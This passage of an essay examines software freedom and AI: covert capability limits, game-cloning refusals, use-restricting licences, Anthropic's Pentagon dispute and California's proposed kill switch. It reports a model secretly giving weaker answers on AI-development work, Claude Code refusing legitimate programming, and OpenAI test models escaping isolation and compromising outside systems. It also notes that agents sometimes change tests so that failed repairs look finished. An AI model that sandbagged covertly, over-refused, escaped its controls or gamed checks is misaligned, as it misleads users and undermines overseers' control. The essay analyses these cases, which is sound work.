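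Anthropic provided an example of secret alteration in June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the new model gave deliberately weaker answers when it detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic mentioned this in a 319-page document about the model, but users saw no warning when it happened. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety, it apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

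The piano teacher would never have encountered those limits, but a programmer who did might have spent days looking for a mistake in their own work. They could have tested the code and found it poor without learning that a better answer was available.

In late October, Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's system prompt to steer it away from recreating other people's games. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* quotes an employee, Addy Osmani, as saying that using Claude to infringe intellectual property violated company policy. Users complained that Claude Code was also refusing legitimate work. Walled Culture relays the case of Jarred Walton, who was testing software he was developing himself when Claude started refusing on 31 October. He carried on with an older Claude model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's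 game cloning ban*, Anthropic had changed the instruction by 5 November so that Claude would offer to make an original game in the same genre.

Anthropic's concern was reasonable, because the freedom to copy a game harms the game's owners. But the speed of the changes is more relevant to Hatta's point. Anthropic made a class of programs harder to write by adding two sentences, then made them easier to write again within a week. A slightly broader instruction could have stopped Blanchard from rewriting chardet or Thomas from imitating Photoshop.

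Anthropic's commercial terms go further by forbidding customers to use its services to build a competing product. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes the clause and describes how xAI staff lost access to Claude in the code editor Cursor. The users Maffulli describes may therefore be free to use an AI coding tool to replace almost any program except the tool itself.

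Still, Hatta overstates the similarity between this dependence and the old kind. When an assistant finishes a program, the user has a copy with its source code. If Anthropic shut Claude down, chardet 7 would keep working and Blanchard could edit it by hand. The piano teacher couldn't edit her calendar by hand, but she could take it to another assistant or to a human programmer. Stallman would presumably call the assistant SaaSS, but she would be much better off than GPT-4o's users, who were left with nothing they could run.

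She could also use an assistant that runs on her own computer or on one she rents. Walled Culture predicts that restrictions like Anthropic's will push people towards open-weight models, which it thinks are now nearly as capable. Hatta answers that she could not tell from the weights whether somebody had planted harmful material in the training data, which is one reason he wants reproducible builds for models. This is less of a worry for coding assistants than for chatbots, because coding assistants produce source code, which a programmer or another model can inspect before anybody runs it.

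A user who can't read code would have to arrange that inspection, and many won't bother.

### Bans, and what users could share

Free-software projects disagree about whether to accept these tools. Asahi and Gentoo, both free operating systems, forbid AI-generated contributions, and NetBSD generally refuses code that a language model has written or edited. Some campaigners want people to boycott free programs whose developers don't adopt similar rules.

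Danny O'Brien, a writer and digital-rights activist, lists several of these restrictions in *On the Cordon Sanitaire between Free Software and AI* (2026), a post on his blog Oblomovka. He describes the grievances behind them with some sympathy. AI companies' bots overload volunteers' websites while collecting training data, the companies ignore the licences on the code they take, and maintainers have to read many poor AI-written submissions.

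O'Brien nevertheless thinks the movement should adopt AI and that keeping it out is "bad tactics". He points out that free software came out of AI laboratories. He expects AI to help maintainers, who were overworked long before language models arrived, by dealing with bad submissions. He would also welcome a rule that nobody can own what an AI produces, because it would create an endless supply of material that anyone may copy.

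O'Brien's last argument is attractive if the aim is to let people share, but accepting it would defeat the purpose of copyleft, since companies could sell closed versions of public-domain code. He might reply that their customers could have an assistant write their own version. That would be a good answer for a photo editor, but a poor one for a program that runs only on a company's servers.

The bans apply to what people contribute to a project, so they limit users less than they may seem to. Anybody with a copy of Gentoo can still have an assistant change it for private use. The bans restrict passing such changes back through the project, so they affect collective control more than individual control. Maintainers have a good reason for this, since accepting code means looking after it for years.

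But private changes could weaken collective control as they become more common, even without any bans. If ten thousand people each have an assistant adapt the same calendar program, there may be ten thousand versions, and a security fix for the original may not work on all of them. Each person gets the calendar they want but benefits less from other people's repairs.

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026) discusses the problem of sharing in *Reclaiming our Freedom in the AI Era*, a speech for the PyCon Ireland conference on 20 November. He asks how people will examine and improve what others have made with AI, move it to a different system, find one another, build trust and earn a living from contributing. He calls these the "missing mechanisms" of the AI economy and says developers will have to invent them.

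He notes that early free software lacked some mechanisms too, and gives the example of patch, a tool by the programmer Larry Wall that let people send each other only the lines they had changed. The recipient's computer then made the same changes to its own copy. However, patch works only if both people start from nearly the same code.

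## Limits on use: responsible-AI licences and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic protects itself by forbidding customers to build competing products with Claude. Other limits on use are meant to protect people who may never use the software, such as someone the police are using it to watch. Freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, rules out both kinds of limit, but the second kind is much harder to object to.

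### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use a model, and often change and share it, but forbid certain harmful applications, such as surveillance and crime prediction. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues date the idea to 2018 and estimate that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) lists Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma models and many of DeepSeek's models among those whose licences restrict use. DeepSeek's R1 is an exception because its MIT licence has no such restrictions.

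The restrictions pass to later users in much the same way that copyleft passes on freedoms. Suppose a university publishes a face-recognition model under a RAIL that allows changes, and a company fine-tunes it and sells the result to a police force. According to the licences' own website, Responsible AI Licenses, anyone who uses, modifies, redistributes or repackages something made from the model must keep to the original restrictions. The police force is therefore supposed to obey the university's restrictions, although the two have never dealt with each other.

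Stallman had already objected to such terms in 2023, when he wrote on a GNU mailing list that every language model he had heard of was either secret or under a nonfree licence that restricted freedom 0. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation published a post specifically against RAIL. The Foundation calls any licence that denies users their freedom "by definition nonfree and unethical" in the post's summary, which *RAIL* (wxie, 2026) reproduces. A licence that forbids crime prediction is nonfree by definition, because it doesn't let people run the program for whatever purpose they choose, but the claim that it is unethical needs a separate argument.

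The post, which Slashdot quotes at length, gives several. RAIL doesn't require developers to provide what users need to control their computing, so a developer can forbid surveillance and still have complete power over its users. The foundation thinks the moral language mainly helps to market such models. It also says that denying people a program stops them from using it "for the common good". For example, a human rights group might want to run face recognition on videos of soldiers beating prisoners, which a ban on surveillance could well cover. To reduce injustice, the foundation instead wants governments and communities to support free tools, and developers to use strong copyleft and give their copyrights to organisations that can enforce it.

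The first argument is correct, but RAIL is being criticised for not doing something it isn't meant to do. A licence can protect the people being filmed without helping the person operating the camera. The remedy is also rather weak, because a police force can comply fully with the GPL and keep watching people.

The foundation made a better argument in its January 2025 review of Meta's licence for Llama 3.1. Slashdot reported its objection that the licence claims powers for the licensor that only democratically elected governments should exercise, by making laws. The people Meta restricts did not elect it to decide what counts as harmful and can't vote it out.

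The best reply from supporters of these licences is that without them, some developers might publish nothing. The RAIL website warns of a moral dilemma for developers that can "harm the dissemination of scientific research", and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute asks readers to imagine building a model they want to release openly while worrying about what people will do with it. If a developer in that position published nothing, users would lose all four freedoms instead of part of one. Stallman holds that no software is better than nonfree software, but that is especially hard to accept here, because people may be able to run a RAIL-licensed model at home, study it and fine-tune it for almost anything they want.

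Supporters can also answer the point about democracy by noting that a licence adds to the law and doesn't replace it. According to *New Tools are Needed*, PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise for digital regulators, prefers very open models whose licence "does not allow unethical usage". PEReN isn't a parliament, but its view suggests that a public authority may welcome such licences.

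A Slashdot reader found it ironic that the foundation opposes licences against harm when it has always used licences to restrict actions it considers harmful. The foundation can reply that copyleft limits how people pass a program on, not what they run it for. Although that difference is real, it doesn't explain why a licence may forbid keeping source code from a customer but may not forbid uses that help jail the wrong person.

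It is unclear whether the restrictions work. Someone who breaks the GPL usually sells a product that other people can examine, but there is no such product when a police force runs a model on its own computers. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, a guide for researchers, says enforcement is still developing and looks to copyleft's defenders, including the Free Software Foundation, for direction. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, wonders whether one of these licences was meant more to express concern than to pursue unethical uses. *New Tools are Needed* calls for more research on whether the licences are effective. The figure of 40,000 repositories reflects the idea's popularity with developers but gives very little evidence of how many harmful uses it stopped.

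Criminals will ignore such a clause. A large organisation with lawyers is more likely to read it and either comply or demand its removal.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the policy for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

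In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, wanted to put Claude on a new platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each restriction. He said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The first reason is a technical warning, and a Slashdot reader recalls that Java, a widely used programming language, long carried a similar restriction against safety-critical uses. The second is a judgement about how a government ought to treat its citizens, which is closer to RAIL.

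The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted by WFMD). The Department's complaint was about who decides how the military may use the technology. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Joel Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supports the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a military can't plan around a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

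The dispute then moved quickly:

- On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" or become a designated supply-chain risk. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he said might let the Department compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.
- On 26 February Amodei refused, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
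- On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic. The Department relied on two different laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged it in two courts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

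The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define the risk differently. The law applied in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or maliciously add an unwanted function. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had denied it due process. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here" about a new contract. She left the Department free to choose another supplier.

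In the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Department by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the ruling's main passages. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It also found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

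Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and thought it required deception, so it would not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the second designation in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In September the Department already expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads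 off Anthropic by October* (2026).

### How much power did Anthropic have over the military?

Michael's memo in support of the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also feared that the Department would depend on a "black box" with "hidden biases or backdoors". Stallman has warned of similar dangers in proprietary software for decades.

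The first warning was wrong. According to the California court, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it was deployed for the military. The company couldn't see what officials typed, and it could enforce its two restrictions only through the contract. The Department also tested each new model before using it. Such an arrangement would have protected GPT-4o's users from overnight changes to their assistant.

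The government then changed its argument, saying that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. The D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department can't rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber". A customer who can keep an old copy but can't make a new one does depend on the developer, and more so when the technology improves every few months.

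But the government also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so the same worry applies to whatever replaces it. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" still trains the next version, and the Department still can't read the weights to see what is in them. Kuhn and Stallman would call switching suppliers a choice of masters. The military asked for a contract clause, but to end its dependence it would need models it could retrain itself, along with their training data.

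### Does it matter that the user is a state?

Under the free-software argument, Anthropic is at fault because Claude is nonfree for everyone who uses it, not because the company resisted the Pentagon. If Anthropic had dropped both restrictions, the military would have been allowed to use Claude for more purposes, but it still couldn't have studied or changed the program, and Stallman would still have called the company's power unjust. He would say the same about a competitor that accepted all the Department's terms.

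Stallman thinks states have a particularly strong claim to control their software. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, he argues that public agencies do their computing for the people and must not let private parties control it. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a similar argument more bluntly in April, when he wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

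But Kuhn and Stallman's distinction between freedom and power weakens the case for letting an army run software for any purpose. When an army decides whom to watch or what a weapon may attack, nearly all the consequences fall on other people. A right to run software for those purposes protects the army's power, and it is hard to defend by arguing that people should control their own computing. A Slashdot reader, dgatwood, made a similar objection to the foundation's post, pointing out that governments hold data the public doesn't have and could put AI on armed drones.

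The foundation argues that legislators should restrain the army, and the "all lawful uses" term roughly follows that approach. This works if the law is up to date and somebody enforces it. Anthropic complained that the law on surveillance is out of date. Congress could update it, and its decision would have far more authority than a company's usage policy. Until it does, "lawful" may cover uses that legislators never considered, and the Department will often be the first to interpret the word.

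Even so, a vendor's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, because companies also restrict harmless users. In 2025 the standard commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix this, but a public agency had to ask a company's permission to do its job.

Pettit's idea of domination gives a clearer reason to treat a state differently, because Anthropic could hardly interfere with the military at will or with impunity. Hegseth told the company that the Department had "many other vendors to choose from". A customer that can move its most secret work in about seven months is much better placed than someone who has built a small business around one model.

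The Department's power over Anthropic was greater. It attached a very large penalty to refusing, which Pettit would count as interference. The California court accepted evidence that the government's measures would cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took effect again. Whether the Department acted with impunity depends on the appeal. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat.

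So how much a vendor's power matters should depend on who the user is. An individual subscriber has a stronger complaint than an army with a procurement budget and the law behind it. But that doesn't make Anthropic the right party to decide what the army may do.

### Weights that nobody can recall

With open-weight models, there may be no vendor in a position to refuse a use. The California court describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and makes users accept a usage policy. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without the monitoring software. The usage policy becomes a licence clause, which criminals ignore. The training is still in the weights, but users who are free to change the model can also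 remove the safeguards that training gave it.

The developer also can't take back weights it has published. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's flattery for everybody within days of noticing it. A developer who discovers that its published model is helping people break into hospitals can remove it from its website, but copies already downloaded will keep working, and a compulsory shutoff wouldn't stop them either. Free-software advocates normally consider this permanence a great advantage.

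Collective control makes the problem worse, because a criminal with no technical skill needs only one capable person to publish a version without safeguards.

Free software has always been available to bad people, including hostile armies, and the movement accepted this. That was easier to accept when the program was a text editor, which doesn't make its user any better at committing crimes. A model that can do a skilled hacker's work supplies the skill as well as the tool. This may greatly increase the number of people who can do serious damage, and the victims never chose to take that risk.

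One response is to publish a model that is worse at the dangerous task. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. It had left cyberattack material out of the model's training, which lowered the score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%.

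That is a substantial reduction by one measure, since the model now fails twice as many of the tests, but Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over its previous model. Much of what makes a model good at attacking computers is probably general skill at programming and reasoning, which no developer wants to leave out. The scores also don't show how many real attacks the difference would prevent, or how hard it would be to restore the missing ability.

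Moonshot's method fits the free-software definition much better than RAIL does. Leaving hacking ability out of a model doesn't prohibit any use of it, and users may add the ability themselves, whereas a licence against hacking denies them freedom 0. The method does hurt people who would have used the ability to test their own defences, and they can't tell what else the developer left out unless it publishes the training data.

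### The danger of keeping control in a few hands

Critics of restricted release reply that keeping the weights secret is also dangerous. If only a few companies have the strongest models, their executives decide what everybody else can do with them, and one instruction can affect every user at once, as happened with Grok. A government can also pressure those companies, as Hegseth did when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act. A state that can compel one supplier gets access to a system that nobody else has. Amodei himself warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in a January 2026 essay that the California court quotes.

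This is a serious argument, but the Pentagon dispute supports it less than it first appears to. If Claude had been free software, the Department could have used it for mass surveillance without asking anybody. Anthropic could refuse only because it had kept legal control. Its refusal also may not have prevented much, since OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic lost its place.

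Open weights do more for people outside the government. With a copy of the weights, a newspaper investigating the army, or a small country that has quarrelled with Washington, could keep using a model because neither a company nor the American government could withdraw it. They would still not match the army, which has more computers.

Better evidence could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers could ask people without hacking experience to attack a simulated network, and compare those who have an open-weight model with those who have a monitored service or only ordinary tools. If the open-weight group did little better, the safety objection would be much weaker for that model. Investigators could also record which models criminals use. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity in October 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI, so investigators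 should be able to see whether a type of attack becomes more common when open models catch up. A rise wouldn't be conclusive by itself, because attackers use closed models too.

Evidence about concentrated control would show how often companies and governments abuse it, and whether courts, competitors or customers stop them. Anthropic's case will be a small part of that evidence. If the full D.C. Circuit lets the designation stand, other suppliers will have good reason to accept whatever terms the government wants, and it will be harder to argue that private companies can act as a check on the state.

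We can learn little about rare disasters from either kind of evidence. The risk of a catastrophic cyberattack could be serious even if a year passes without one, and so could the risk of someone using a closed model to entrench a government. However, a developer can publish withheld weights later but can't take back weights it has published. That is a good reason to test a model for dangerous abilities first and to delay its release if the tests go badly, but not to withhold a model that passes them.

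## California's proposed emergency shutoff for AI models

A developer can't take back weights it has published, but it can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. In autumn 2026 California began considering whether to require developers of the most powerful models to have a reliable way to shut them down, and whether the state should be able to order a shutdown. The proposal is awkward for the free-software movement because a shutoff might protect people from a dangerous program, but would also give legal backing to somebody else's power to stop a program they use.

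### From Newsom's order to the November recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. Its preamble refers to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, which had defeated AI companies' security measures and worked to hack other companies, sometimes "undetected for months". Newsom told the state's Government Operations Agency to advise him by 16 November on whether several changes to state law were feasible and likely to work. They included:

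- placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models,
- requiring independent checks of the safety documents that these companies must already file,
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an independent verification organisation would keep testing, and
- making companies report more kinds of incident in which they lose control of a model.

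The order also set deadlines for state agencies to carry out two new laws on verification organisations and AI auditors. But it "does not require a shutoff yet", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), and Newsom did not specify who would be allowed to use one.

According to a legislative analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier bill, SB 1047 of 2024, would have required developers of frontier models to build in a way to shut them down. Newsom vetoed that bill, but Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that his order revived parts of it.

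Five days after signing the order, Newsom named four experts to advise the agency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists them as:

- Jason Goldman, who led product work at Google and Twitter and was the White House's first chief digital officer,
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and on legal systems for AI,
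- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and former acting director of the White House science office, and
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the United States AI Safety Institute.

Goldman said the hardest questions included "who verifies a frontier lab's safety claims" and whether anyone can reliably shut a model down.

California published the recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards and could limit the use of AI to design its successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026)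 adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days.

The new proposals go well beyond SB 53, the law on frontier AI that California passed in 2025. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Under the new proposals, the state could overrule a company that wanted to keep its model running.

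The recommendations are not law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### The responses of the FSF and the EFF

The Free Software Foundation responded on 27 September, before anyone had proposed a state shutdown power. *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (Hall, 2026) quotes a post by the foundation's campaigns manager, Greg Farough. He objected to centralising power over people's computing, especially in the companies that supply the models, but not to shutoffs as such. He wrote that control over the technology people use is "a fundamental part of software freedom". He thought Newsom was wise to want independent checks, but argued that even these set "too dangerous of a precedent", because people cannot trust even a well-intentioned independent organisation to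 verify the switch. He asked the agency to put the individual user's freedom and dignity first.

Hall takes this to imply that only the person using the software should be able to activate a kill switch. She says this is her own reading, and that if Farough doesn't mean it, he should. The words she quotes don't imply this, because putting users first could also mean giving each of them a switch, or a right to challenge a shutdown, while still letting others shut the software down.

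Farough's distrust of verifiers has some basis. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. To address this, under the November recommendations California would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that were not independent enough. Officials would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. These measures would make auditors depend less on the companies and more on the state.

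An organisation that only tests a shutoff switch has much less power over users than one that can use it. The main danger is that the tester certifies a switch that doesn't work. If it published its test methods and results, other experts could look for mistakes. Users can't test the switch themselves, because shutting off a hosted model would turn the model off for everyone on that server.

In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, welcomed the order as a chance for a needed public discussion. But it argued that the most immediate harms are "not about sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence" and are already happening, for example through biased automated decisions about employment.

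A shutoff would do very little for a job applicant whom a biased program has rejected. Free software might not help her either, since the employer is the program's user and might be happy with it. But in the incidents that Newsom cited, agents had already broken into companies' computers, so legislators have reason to deal with both problems.

### Who could hold the switch?

Four parties could plausibly have the power to stop a model, and each would protect people from something different.

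| Who can stop the model | What this protects against | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each user | An assistant that harms the person using it | The user doesn't notice a danger to others, or wants to cause it |
| The operator | An accident that the company wants to end | The company keeps a profitable but dangerous model running, or withdraws a harmless one |
| An auditor | A company that ignores a danger | The auditor depends on the company, or answers to nobody |
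| The state | A company or an auditor that refuses to act | Officials use an emergency as a pretext |

Hall proposes that users should be able to stop a program that is working for them, and that nobody else should be able to. Few people would disagree with the first part. A user whose agent starts deleting her email shouldn't have to ask the company to stop it. The second part is much harder to defend when the program endangers other people.

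Suppose a million people use the same agent, and a hundred of them are using it to attack hospitals, some without realising. If the other 999,900 switched off their agents, the attacks would continue. The hospitals can't switch off the attacking agents because they aren't the users, so they need someone else to do it. By Kuhn and Stallman's definition, keeping an agent running while it attacks a hospital is an exercise of power rather than freedom, so their principle doesn't support letting only the attacker switch it off.

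One of the incidents behind California's proposals raises a further problem for the user-only rule. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company ran its models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not instructed them to target Hugging Face. The user was OpenAI, running its own software on its own computers. A rule that only users may shut a model off would therefore have left the decision entirely to OpenAI, the kind of company whose power especially worries Farough.

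The operator of a hosted model already has some way to shut it off. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o without an emergency law, and users could not prevent it. Requiring OpenAI to have a well-tested shutoff would therefore add little to its power over users. Letting the state order a shutdown would be a bigger change, because someone outside the company could then make the decision.

Farough's warning about a precedent is much stronger for models that people run on their own computers. The developer or the state would need a back door to stop those copies remotely, like the one Amazon used to delete Kindle books. Users with the four freedoms could remove the back door, so a compulsory shutoff would work only if the law or the hardware stopped them from changing the program. That would mean locking people's computers much as TiVo locked its recorders, and the lock would also affect everybody who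 wanted to run a harmless model.

One recommendation is that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut down their models. If legislators applied this to every copy of a model, no developer could comply after publishing the weights, so the rule would in effect forbid open-weight releases of all the models it covered, even those without dangerous abilities. Legislators could instead apply the rule only to copies that a developer or another host runs on its servers. People could then still run their own models, but the law would not cover some dangerous copies.

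### When a public shutoff is domination

A state that can shut down an AI model can interfere with the people who use it. Under Pettit's definition, the state dominates those people only if it can interfere at will and with impunity. A fire inspector, for example, can close a restaurant without the owner's consent but does not necessarily dominate the owner, because the fire code limits the reasons for closing a restaurant and the owner can challenge the decision.

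A law could limit a shutoff in the same way. For example, if agents started breaking into water companies' computers at night, a named official could order the operator to stop the model on written evidence of immediate danger to other people. The order could cover only the version responsible and expire after three days unless a judge renewed it. The official would have to publish the reasons as soon as it was safe, and could face penalties for misusing the power.

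Users would need their own right to challenge a shutoff order, because the company might not defend their interests. A company already planning to retire an expensive model might welcome an official reason to do it early. Someone who had built a business around that model would have more reason to object.

Such a law would protect people from arbitrary decisions much better than a company's promise would. OpenAI's chief executive could decide for himself what "plenty of notice" meant, whereas an official could not redefine an emergency at will if a court made the final decision.

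The law would have to work quickly, though. An immediate shutdown comes before any hearing, so the official would have some discretion during the first hours or days. A court that took months to correct a mistake would be little help to users. Anthropic went to court over its designation as a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and one of the two designations was still in force in late November. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is also a reason to fear that officials would threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated argument with a company. A good law would make such threats hard to carry out, for example by requiring evidence of danger that a judge could examine.

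The Free Software Foundation has argued that only democratically elected governments should have some of the powers that Meta claimed in its Llama licence. By that reasoning, a legislature has a better claim than a company to decide when a model is too dangerous to run. The argument is weaker for users outside California, who can't vote there but could lose the same assistant. A right to challenge a shutdown would give them some protection if California extended it to them.

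### When the developer doesn't fully control the program either

Kuhn and Stallman ask who should control the code people use, "you, or an elite few". Stallman argues that users of free software control their computers, assuming that the computers are "loyal and do what the users' programs tell them to do". An AI agent, however, is a program that may not do what anyone tells it to do. OpenAI had the source code, the weights and the servers, but its models still got past the controls it had set.

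AI agents also sometimes cheat on ordinary tasks. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might change the test that checks the repair.

Suppose a developer has trained its agent not to do this, but the agent still cheats in one run out of a hundred. A customer who gives it 1,000 repairs would get about ten that only look finished. The developer might lower that rate with more work, but it can't simply decide that the cheating will stop, so it has at best partial control over the agent.

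An agent that cheats on tasks won't necessarily resist a shutdown, but relying on a shutoff that instructs the model to stop would still be unwise. An operator can instead stop the computers that run the model and cancel the passwords its agents use, without the model's cooperation. This could still fail if an agent had already started programs on somebody else's computers. Newsom's order was right to ask for continuing tests, because a control that works on one model may not work on later ones.

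A developer can have power over users without fully controlling its models. On the more charitable reading of Stallman's first step, power belongs to whoever's decision stands. If a customer wants to keep a model and the company wants to replace it, the company's decision stands, even if it can't predict everything the replacement will do. Similarly, a landlord, not his tenants, decides whether his badly trained guard dog stays in the building, and his inability to make it obey adds to their problems.

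However, some of what happens to users is nobody's decision. If an agent deletes a customer's files when neither she nor the company wanted it to, the company hasn't used the agent to impose its will on her. On Pettit's account, only people and organised groups can dominate, so the account covers the company's power to deploy such an agent but not the deletion itself. The deletion is closer to an accident, though the company may well be to blame for it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, so the company may have to defend itself on the question of blame.

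The usual free-software remedy is also less complete here. The four freedoms can give users only the control that the developer has. If the developer of an agent that cheats gave everyone its weights and training data, users would have full legal control over the agent, but it would cheat just as often until somebody improved it. More people could look for the cause, and one of them might publish a better version, as Perplexity did with R1.
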